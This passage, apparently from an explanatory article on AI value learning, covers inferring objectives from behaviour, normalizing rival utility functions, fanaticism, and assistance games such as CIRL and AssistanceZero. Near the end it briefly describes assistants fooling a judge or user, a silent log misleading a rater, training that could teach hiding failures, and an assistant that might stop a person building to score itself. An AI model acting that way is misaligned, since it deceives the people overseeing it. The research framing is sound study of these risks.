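Here x ranges over the other outcomes that o affects, as the person understands the world. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine reduces her chance of flu from 0.2 to 0.05. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to her, even if it has no intrinsic value. A simple learner might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated and keep offering her injections after flu had disappeared. A learner with the fuller model would stop, and would also infer that she'd want an equally effective nasal spray.

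This helps with situations that have never happened, and it limits how strange an inferred objective can be. But the agent can infer that Miriam wants to avoid flu only if it assumes she acts sensibly on her beliefs. If she sought whatever she valued least, the same vaccination would suggest she wanted flu. De Font-Reaulx treats that ambiguity as a separate problem and suggests addressing it with prior information about people's beliefs and values. The paper also leaves open what an agent should do for someone who smokes because they wrongly believe smoking is nearly harmless.

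### Could a language model supply the link?

A newer possible answer is to use large language models. People write about what they do, what they regret, what they meant to do and what they did only for the money. A model trained on enough of this writing may have learned many of the shared assumptions that people use to tell wishes from mistakes. The designer might then be able to ask the model what someone wants, without writing a theory of human error.

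Armstrong and Mindermann's agent could predict everything the person would do, but it still could not determine the person's objective. The record of people's judgements about themselves and each other helps, but that record is also behaviour, so an agent needs some reason to read "I regret it" as a sign of a mistake. It could assume that people usually mean what they write, which is a much weaker assumption than a formula for all their choices.

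The designer still has to choose which of the model's predictions defines the objective. Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest overnight flight and complains of exhaustion afterwards. A good model might predict that they will book the overnight flight again, that a week later they would be happier to have taken the day train, and that they would advise a friend to pay for a hotel. All three predictions could be accurate, but an assistant would book the flight if it acted on the first and the train if it acted on the second. The designer's choice plays the same role as P2 in Dewey's formula.

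Looking inside the model doesn't remove this choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She may call his bet because she wants the money and her cards make her expect to win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and his confidence makes her expect to lose. If she were a program, someone could read the code to see which of these expectations leads her to call, but only if they knew that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that. With a language model, researchers would have to find the part that represents a person's wishes and distinguish it from parts that represent what the person will do or say.

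Designers sometimes instruct a language model to adopt a persona with certain preferences, such as those of a user it will act for. Using experiments from 2026, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares the preferences that such models reveal in simple choice tests with their behaviour in strategic situations, where several objectives compete. The test results did not consistently explain the behaviour. If a model is given a traveller's preferences, a designer who checks it with a few simple choices therefore can't assume that it will represent the traveller properly in a negotiation.

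Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' own preferences motivate them in realistic tasks. Models choose coherently between pairs of outcomes, and some of these choices reveal preferences that their developers never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. In some tasks, the researchers offered a model an outcome it valued highly in return for good work. They concluded that coherent choices in a test are not evidence that the same preferences affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. The study did not directly test how well models understand people, but it shows that a utility function can fit one set of choices well and still predict the rest of an agent's behaviour poorly, even when researchers can run as many tests as they like.

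The designer also has to decide which version of a model to query. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, make the model less like a person. An earlier version may therefore show more accurately what people do, including their mistakes. The finished assistant is better at answering direct questions about what someone wants, but if RLHF was part of its training, its answers also reflect what raters liked.

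## Putting rival utility functions on one scale

When behaviour leaves several objectives possible, an agent can still act by averaging over them, but the average depends on the scale of each utility function as well as its probability. After the express delivery, the trip-booking assistant was 80% sure that the traveller valued time, so the flight was worth 0.8 and the train 0.2. Multiplying the money-saver's utilities by 10 raises the train's score to 10 and leaves the flight's at 0. The train is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 against 0.8 for the flight, so the assistant books the train, even though the evidence and the money-saver's preference for the train are unchanged.

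A person's preferences don determine the scale of their utility function. In standard decision theory, utilities represent preferences among gambles. If a money-saver gives 1 to the cheap train, 0.7 to the mid-priced train and 0 to the flight, they are indifferent between taking the mid-priced train for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the cheap train and a 30% chance of the flight. Scores of 10, 7 and 0 describe the same preferences, and so do 11, 8 and 1. When an agent averages over candidate utility functions, adding a constant to one candidate's scores raises every option's average by the same amount and is harmless, but multiplying them changes how much that candidate counts against the others.

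Rescaling a candidate has the same effect on the agent's choices as changing its prior. If s is the factor that multiplies a candidate's utilities, only the product

P(θ) · s · P(h | θ)

affects what the agent does. With equal priors and a factor of 10, the assistant makes the same bookings as it would with no factor and prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of money. A designer who argues carefully for an even prior but leaves the units to chance has therefore not decided how much each candidate counts. Dewey's pool of utility functions has the same gap, since P2 supplies probabilities but no units.

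### What noisy choices reveal

In the Boltzmann model, choices reveal only the product of β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and the difference in utility between options. If each candidate utility function can have its own β, no amount of choice data will determine how to scale the candidates relative to one another.

If every candidate must use the same β, the factor does affect the predictions. Suppose it applies to deliveries too, so express is worth 10 less than standard to the money-saver. At β = 1.39, the money-saver would order express about once in a million times. One express order then lowers that candidate's probability from 0.5 to about one in 840,000, and the assistant books the flight after all.

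A shared β therefore sets a common unit. When β is 1.39, a utility gap of 1 is the difference that makes someone choose the better option four times as often as the worse one. This is sensible if people take more care when more is at stake, especially if all the candidate utility functions describe the same person using the same website. But errors also have other causes. If the site prints prices in large type and leaves users to work out journey times, someone who wants to save money will make fewer mistakes than someone who cares just as much about saving time. Under a shared β, the money-saver's accuracy would count as a sign of stronger preferences. Comparisons between people are riskier still. A bargain hunter may never miss a saving of one dollar, while a parent rushing to a hospital picks the wrong ticket one time in five, and a shared β would then imply that the dollar matters more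 to the bargain hunter than the right ticket does to the parent.

Money is another possible unit. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving $1 the same value under every candidate. If a time-valuer would pay $200 to have the flight instead of the train, and a money-saver would pay $50 to have the train, the flight is worth 0.8 × 200 = 160 and the train 0.2 × 50 = 10. The method gives strange answers for a candidate that places little value on dollars, because everything else is then worth a vast number of them. The commenter proposed replacing the dollar with a small share of everything a person owns, and thought the approach reasonable for learning one person's values. Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar is a local property, so two nearly identical utility functions could get very different weights.

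### Normalizing by the spread

Most work on this problem comes from philosophy, where it concerns people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory scores the available actions, as a candidate utility function does. A normalization method divides each candidate's scores by some measure of how widely those scores vary.

Suppose the assistant can book a second-class seat on the slow train, a first-class seat on the same train, or the flight. The money-saver's utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The time-valuer's are 0, 0 and 1, because both seats arrive at the same time. The probability that the traveller values time is 0.52. Three common methods use these measures:

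- Range normalization divides by the difference between the best and worst scores.
- Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the money-saver, the mean is 5 and the squared distances are 25, 0 and 25, so the standard deviation is √(50/3), or about 4.08.
- Mean-to-maximum normalization divides by the difference between the average score and the best one.

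| Method | Divisor for the money-saver | Divisor for the time-valuer | Second class | First class | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | **4.80** | 2.40 | 0.52 |
| Range | 10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | **0.52** |
| Variance | 4.08 | 0.471 | **1.18** | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| Mean to maximum | 5 | 0.667 | **0.96** | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The agent books the flight under range normalization and second class under the other two methods. The time-valuer's scores are all at the extremes, so their standard deviation is large relative to their range, and variance normalization shrinks them more.

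### The case for variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) judged normalization methods by a principle of equal say, under which equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions. They argued that range normalization fails badly. In their example, Sophie gives 99% probability to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony, and 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalization makes one lie as bad as the whole difference between those extremes, so she must not lie to a murderer even to save her family. The result would be the same if the second theory had a probability of 0.000001%.

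Mean-to-maximum normalization has a different fault. It gives more influence to a theory that rates most options about equally and a few as terrible than to one that rates most about equally and a few as wonderful, even when the two are mirror images.

Two formal arguments favour normalizing by variance. In one, a theory's scores for n options are a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score all options equally lie on a line, and a theory's distance from that line measures its influence. With straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. Other definitions of distance lead instead to range normalization or to a method based on distances from the median.

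The other argument supposes that the decision is open and someone adds a little probability to one theory. The chance that this changes the decision from B to A is proportional to the gap between A and B under that theory. If the decision does change, the gain by that theory's standards equals that gap. The expected gain therefore depends on the squared gap, and equalizing it across theories means equalizing the variance. A designer who counts only the chance of changing the decision would equalize the average gap instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues preferred variance because it follows from what they considered the most natural version of both arguments.

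Giving each candidate utility function equal say is harder to justify for a value learner. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raised the objection that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. The assistant's candidates are hypotheses about one traveller. Suppose one hypothesis is that the traveller mildly prefers trains, and another is that the traveller has panic attacks on planes. The second deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it because more is at stake, but normalization removes that difference.

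### Which options to count

In the three-option example, nobody should book first class, because it costs more than second class and arrives no sooner. Yet if the site stops selling it, each candidate has only a best and a worst option, all three methods treat the candidates alike, and the assistant books the flight. Under variance normalization, a railway could therefore win a booking by advertising a seat it never expects to sell. Under mean-to-maximum normalization, the airline could win the booking back by listing the same flight twice, which would make the flight worth 1.04 and second class 0.77.

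Normalizing separately for each decision can also produce cycles. Suppose one candidate with probability 0.4 ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, and two others with probability 0.3 each rank them A, C, B and B, A, C. When only two options are available, any normalization by spread reduces to a probability-weighted majority vote. The agent then chooses B over A by 0.7 to 0.3, C over B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A over C by 0.6 to 0.4.

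Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore preferred to normalize once, over all the options someone might ever face, weighted by a prior. A single useless seat then makes almost no difference, and some decisions can matter more to one candidate than to another. The method is much harder to use, because the agent must know roughly where its current options fall among all possible ones. They accepted this for a standard of correct choice that nobody has to apply directly, but an AI designer does have to apply it, which requires a prior over options as well as one over objectives.

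Armstrong's proposal for AI is to normalize over the policies that the agent could follow. For each candidate utility function, the agent calculates the expected utility of every policy, then takes the range, variance or another measure of those values. Armstrong liked the distance from mean to maximum most, because it measures the improvement from a random policy to the best one, and an agent's purpose is to make that improvement. But the range had the best formal properties. It doesn't change if the designer lists a policy twice, or if the agent learns an irrelevant fact before acting.

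Variance does change in the second case. Suppose one candidate utility function depends only on business trips and another only on holidays, and the two holiday bookings are worth 0 and 1. The two holiday policies then have a variance of 0.25. If the agent sees the colour of the ink on each holiday brochure before it books, it gains policies such as "book the good one if the ink is blue and the bad one if it is black". With both colours equally likely, the four policies are worth 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and their variance is 0.125. The holiday candidate's utilities are then scaled up by a further factor of 1.41, while the business candidate's stay the same.

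Irrelevant options can affect the result of every method Armstrong considered, and under each one a candidate utility function can sometimes do better if someone misstates its utilities. One commenter noted that variance has a practical advantage, because a program can estimate it from a sample of policies, while finding the best and worst policies in an enormous set is much harder.

### Voting and bargaining

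Some rules need only each candidate's own comparisons of the options. The simplest is to act on the most probable candidate. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, pointed out that the result depends on how finely someone divides the candidates. If utilitarianism is 90% likely and egoism 10%, the rule follows utilitarianism. But if someone divides utilitarianism into ten equally probable versions, each is only 9% likely, and the rule follows egoism. Choosing the option that is most likely to be right avoids this problem if the versions agree on which option is right, but it ignores how much is at stake.

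Newberry and Ord preferred an imaginary parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option then wins with a chance equal to its share of the votes. This lottery gives minorities something to bargain with. Suppose 60 delegates represent the time-valuer and 40 the money-saver. Without a deal, the flight has a 0.6 chance and the cheap train 0.4, so the lottery is worth 0.6 to the time-valuer's side and 0.4 to the money-saver's. The mid-priced train is worth 0.7 to both, so they agree on it. With 80 delegates, the time-valuer's side expects 0.8 from the lottery and refuses the deal. Multiplying the money-saver's utilities by 10 turns 0.4 and 0.7 into 4 and 7, which changes neither result.

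If the delegates fail to agree, the assistant has a one-in-five chance of booking a train for a traveller who probably wants to fly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a similar scheme with an optional last step that replaces the lottery with its most probable outcome. To choose among possible deals, they use John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the option a with the largest value of

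(U₁(a) − U₁(d)) × (U₂(a) − U₂(d))

where d is what happens without a deal. Multiplying U₂ by 10 multiplies this product by 10 for every option, so the winner stays the same.

Besides choosing d, the designer has to decide which choices to bargain over together. Suppose the assistant must book both transport and a hotel. The time-valuer cares a lot about the flight and slightly prefers a central hotel, while the money-saver cares a lot about a cheap hotel and slightly about the fare. If they bargain over the whole trip, they will settle on the flight and the cheap hotel, but neither has anything to trade if they bargain over each booking separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the agent should consider whatever plans it can decide on now. For people, that rules out planning a whole life at once. A more capable machine could decide on much longer plans, so its verdicts might change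 just because it got better at planning.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to use such rules in small grid versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. One rule gave each moral theory a fixed number of votes to cast over an episode. When there was only one decision, both theories cast all their votes, so the more probable theory won however many people were on the track. The rule also rarely produced a compromise. In one set-up, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and a rule-based theory favoured doing nothing. Diverting was a tolerable second choice for both, but the agent almost never chose it.

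Variance normalization responded to the number of people at risk and chose the compromise. But Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that both theories ranked last. This increased the variance of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the other theory's scores, so utilitarianism got less weight and the agent became less willing to divert the trolley. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how much a better voting rule could help. It shows that any deterministic rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide everything.

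*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories by how strongly a stakeholder believes them, and gives strict priority to those ranked higher. This needs no exchange rate between theories of different rank, but even the smallest gain under a higher-ranked theory outweighs any loss under a lower-ranked one. Comparing theories of equal rank still requires another rule.

An agent that plans for the worst candidate utility function still has to compare scores across candidates, so it needs a common unit as well as a baseline like the one used by the robot that avoided lava.

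### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person is certainly trapped in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand one, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory, with a probability of 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A theory with an absolute duty to help anyone in immediate danger has a probability of 0.01 and scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The averages are

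- left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

so the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues proved that this can always happen with expected values. Whatever the existing theories and options, someone can add theories with as small a total probability as they like that determine the ranking. The same is true of planning for the worst case.

The choice of pool and prior can make this worse. Suppose the pool contains every utility function that a computer program can express, and the prior halves with each extra bit of program. Changing an exponent from 9 to 99 takes a few more bits and reduces the prior about tenfold, but it turns a utility of 10⁹ into one of 10⁹⁹. The longest programs may then dominate the average, or there may be no finite average. With a shared β, a utility function that assigns huge stakes to everyday choices makes confident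 predictions about them and soon loses its probability when they fail. But if the huge stakes arise only in situations nobody has faced, ordinary behaviour provides no evidence against them.

Range normalization puts every candidate utility function on a scale from 0 to 1. This limits the damage, because a candidate with probability p can change the difference in expected utility between two options by at most p. But Sophie's case shows that a candidate with a tiny p can still decide the choice if the other candidates' utilities for everyday options differ by only a tiny fraction of their range.

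Szabo and colleagues proposed trimming instead. For each option, the agent discards the lowest scores, up to a total probability of k, and the highest scores, up to the same total, then averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the robot ignores the absolute duty and goes left. Trimming prevents domination by candidates with a total probability of k or less, but not by those with more. Using the median score prevents domination entirely, but any candidate with a probability above 0.5 then determines the choice, however much the options' scores differ under the other candidates.

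Trimming can discard an improbable candidate that matters. If there is a 5% chance that a traveller has a lung condition that makes flying dangerous, an assistant that trims 10% will ignore that possibility and book the flight. What gets trimmed also depends on how the designer divides the pool. At k = 0.1, the agent keeps a candidate with a probability of 0.12 in full, but if the designer splits it into two near-copies with 0.06 each, the agent discards one of them.

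*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) reduces a theory's weight only for the options it is poorly suited to evaluating. For example, a robot with little time to think might give utilitarianism less weight when an action's consequences are hard to predict. The paper shows that an option can then lose even if every theory prefers it. Suppose one theory scores a flight 10 and a train 9, and another scores them 2 and 1. If the first theory has a weight of 0.1 for the flight and 0.9 for the train, and the second has the remaining weight, the train wins with 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 against the flight's 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

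Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't see it as necessarily a fault. But in this example the reversal depends on where each theory's zero is set. Subtracting 8 from all of the first theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, yet the flight then wins by 2 to 1. Such constants cancel when options are compared only if each theory has the same weight for every option, so a designer who varies the weights needs a common zero too.

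### Leaving the exchange rate open

Treating the exchange rate as one more unknown and averaging over it can lead to opposite bookings, depending on which candidate's unit is used. Suppose the money-saver's unit is equally likely to be worth 10 of the time-valuer's units or a tenth of one. Its average value is 5.05 of the time-valuer's units, so with the original probabilities the train is worth 0.2 × 5.05 = 1.01, more than the flight's 0.8. But the time-valuer's unit is also equally likely to be worth 10 of the money-saver's units or a tenth of one, so in those units the flight is worth 0.8 × 5.05 = 4.04, more than the train's 0.2.

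Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that weighted sums and parliaments have a version of this exchange-rate problem, and that learning objectives from people does not remove it if the result is still a complete ranking. The alternative is to let the agent leave some pairs of options unranked. In the trip example, the flight is the better choice unless the money-saver's unit is worth at least four of the time-valuer's. If the designer is confident that the rate lies between 1/3 and 3, the assistant can book the flight. If the rate could be as high as 10, the assistant has no ranking to act on. It could then do nothing, choose at random, ask the traveller or look for a better option, though Eckersley considered none of these ideal. The designer still has to set limits on the rate, and wider limits mean the assistant will have to stop and ask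 more often.

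## Assistance games

An assistant that cannot rank its options can stop and ask the traveller. So far, the traveller's answers have only been evidence to interpret, like the express delivery. But someone who knows that a machine is watching can act partly to influence what it infers. Assistance games model this by treating the person as a second player.

### The rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The players are a human and a robot, and the designer specifies

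- the possible states of the world, and how likely each is to follow from the last one and the players' actions
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- the possible values of θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that scores each step by the state and the two actions
- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know
- a discount factor γ, which can make later rewards count for less.

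At the start, the human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step, both players see the state, act, and then see what the other did. They receive the same reward, so they share the aim of maximizing the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)

The robot and the human share a reward function, R. This reward is higher when the human has a morning coffee, whoever made it, so sharing it does not lead the robot to seek the coffee for itself.

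The shared reward also affects how the human should behave. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has stayed on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup and get it wrong. An optimal pair of policies can include this kind of teaching and learning, because both players lose reward when the robot misunderstands.

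### One planner for two players

Planning for two players is usually very hard when each knows things the other doesn't, because each has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In CIRL, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that a single planner can solve the game.

A hypothetical coordinator sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, and paperclips otherwise". The human applies the rule to θ and acts. The coordinator then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ from the human's action. The robot sees the same actions and knows the same rule, so its belief about θ always matches the coordinator's.

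Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about the human's objective. If a booking assistant is 80% sure that a traveller values time, it doesn't need to store whether the evidence came from a parcel or a conversation.

The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for planning when part of the state is hidden. It is easier than the general two-player problem but can still be far too large to solve. With three human actions and 20 possible objectives, the coordinator chooses among 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules at every step. Later researchers found much faster methods, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say even these are too slow for a robot to use while helping someone.

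### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show that the best teacher doesn't always do what is best for the task at hand. A human wants office supplies, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much they prefer paperclips to staples. With p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

θ · p + (1 − θ) · q

The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every value of θ equally likely.

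Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot can act as if θ were its average under the posterior. If the robot assumes that the human makes whatever is worth most on their own turn, it can infer θ from what the human makes. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

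Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 from the robot's turn. If θ is below 0.5, making staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total value of 51 for any θ. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that expects this will still respond to each action as before, so neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

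In this game, teaching helps only when the human has little preference either way. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching increases the total reward of 69 by about 0.27. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed only one such game to prove that the best response to a robot that expects expert behaviour can be to depart from that behaviour.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

Their experiment tested a larger task, in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. Halfway through, the robot started again from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. It learned from the demonstration with the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues had used on taxi routes.

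An expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. An instructive demonstrator also visited the other valuable area. It worked out which features the robot would expect to see from a person with the true θ, then chose a path that balanced matching those features against earning reward during the demonstration.

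The researchers tested both demonstrators on 500 randomly sampled reward functions. After the instructive demonstrations, the robot collected more reward and inferred the true function more closely. However, the instructive demonstrator knew how the robot would learn, which real users usually won't know.

A second experiment varied the β that the robot assumed for the human. Regret, the reward lost through not knowing θ, was lowest at an intermediate value. With β near 0, the robot learns nothing. If β is very high, the robot expects the human to take only the best path, and many reward functions have the same best path, so the human can't show which one is right. At intermediate values, the robot can treat a detour through a fairly good area as evidence that the area has some reward. The best β for teaching may therefore differ from the one that best describes how people behave.

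### What the robot takes an action to mean

In an assistance game, the robot's likelihood comes from the human's policy, so the designer still has to assume a policy. After the human makes two staples, the robot's mean estimate of θ is 0.25 if it assumes the human acts as an expert and 0.22 if it assumes the human acts as a teacher. The estimate would be 0.17 if the robot assumed the human made staples only when θ was below a third.

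The optimal pair of policies includes one for the human, but solving the game still leaves this choice open because a game can have several equilibria, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's. In the office-supply game, two paperclips could signal staples and two staples could signal paperclips. The human would lose at most 2 by using this code, and neither player would gain by changing alone. If the robot expects this code but the human uses the obvious one, a human who wants only staples makes two of them and receives 90 paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a human to follow the agreed policy, and left the coordination problem to future work.

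Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proposed a way for the robot to find a natural convention. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and robot will each add one. The low shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. A correct block adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1.

An ordinary robot assumes that the human builds as if alone. For the low shape, the human would put a block at the side, and for the tall one, either place would do. If the robot starts with a probability b for the low shape, a block at the side raises it to at most

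2b / (1 + b)

however reliable the robot takes the human to be. With b = 0.2, the limit is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and completes the tall shape again. Someone who wants the low shape has no way to get it.

The alternative, called a pragmatic robot, assumes that the human is teaching an ordinary robot that sometimes makes mistakes. A human who wants the tall shape from an ordinary robot does better to start on top, which leaves no doubt about the goal, while one who wants the low shape does better to start at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore interprets a block on top as a sign of the tall shape and a block at the side as a sign of the low one. If it assumes that the teacher is perfectly reliable, a single move makes it certain of the shape.

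They proved that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies in any game where the reasoning gives each objective its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The office-supply game doesn't qualify, because teaching slightly reduces the human's reward. The result also depends on the human having a high β. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot's slips, a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape to only about 0.36 if the human's β is 1.39, the same as the traveller's. If the human's β is 5, the probability rises to 0.71.

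People don't always try to teach the robot, though, a problem Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan raised in 2019. In the block game, for example, someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. The table gives the average reward when 80% of people want the tall shape.

| | The person teaches | The person builds as if alone |
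|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot is the better choice here only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots still give people more control, because someone who learns how the robot interprets their moves can always get the shape they want. This is a good argument for a robot with regular users, who have time to learn, but it is weaker for a machine that strangers use once.

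### Helping before the objective is known

A designer could instead separate learning from helping, so that the system first learns a reward function from people and then optimizes it without learning anything more. Developers usually train chat models this way, using a reward model. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better if it learns and helps at the same time.

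One reason is that the assistant can wait to see which questions matter. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to value time or money, asking which lowers the payoff by 0.1, and the flight is sold out half the time. As before, the right ticket is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. When the flight is sold out, the remaining option is equally likely to be right or wrong, so it is worth 0.5 on average. A booking system that has to learn the preference first always asks, and its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.65. An assistant that checks for seats first asks only when the flight is available, and its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

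The robot can also start on work that suits almost any objective and learn from how the person reacts. It could do neither in the office-supply game, because the human's turn was only for teaching and the robot's was only for producing.

Shah and colleagues showed that if the designer fixes the human's policy in advance, finding the assistant's best response also means solving a POMDP. The human is then part of the environment, so the designer no longer has to assume an equilibrium but needs a good model of what people do.

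### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person in a version of the video game Minecraft builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. The house θ assigns one of ten block types, including air, to every position in a small grid. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong one subtracts 1, whichever player makes it. The assistant needs to know little about the house to help dig the foundations, but a lot to help decorate it.

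With a standard trial-and-error algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and reduced the reward. Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed made it a little more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

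The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing which house the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network uses the history to predict which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests promising actions and estimates how much reward is still to come. The search uses these outputs to try out sequences of actions, which it scores by their average reward over the possible houses.

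Training the assistant required a simulated person, and eight models of one were tested. Two sought reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people building 18 houses, nine of them with a human assistant. The other three combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of the eight models with real people. A model's prediction error is higher when it assigned less probability to what people building alone did.

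| Simulated person | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeker, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with reward-seekers did worst. Those trained with planning imitators did best, and the researchers used one of them from then on. With a simulated person of the same kind, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

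In a test of the AssistanceZero assistant, 16 people each built one house several times. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to imitate such an expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. If the AssistanceZero assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of that row.

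This is good evidence that an assistant can help real people while still unsure which of an enormous number of objectives they have. The comparison with imitation is less decisive, because only nine of the recordings included a human assistant to imitate. The comparison also didn't include a complete RLHF system, since it is hard to say whether a single step left or right was helpful.

Laidlaw and colleagues could learn the link between behaviour and objective from so few recordings because they had given each person a blueprint, so they knew θ for every recorded action. This avoided the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann had found with inferring people's objectives and mistakes together, but most things people want from an assistant don't come with a blueprint.

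The researchers also outlined how to train chat models this way. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would read the description and judge whether the chat had completed the task. Because the judge's score would determine the reward, the chat model would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to fool the user. The judge might still be fooled if it sees only the conversation, just as a silent installation log fooled a rater. For programming tasks, the researchers suggested hidden tests, which would catch bugs the user misses, as long as the tests cover them.

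### When the person sees only part of the world

In CIRL, both players see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which either player may see only part of it. One of its examples is similar to the silent log. An assistant tries to install a program, succeeds half the time, and can turn on a log that reports the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without the log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person doesn't run it and scores 0. With the log, they run it only after a success, and the expected value is 0.5. The assistant therefore turns the log on, even though it may reveal a failure. Training on raters' choices could instead teach an assistant to hide that failure.

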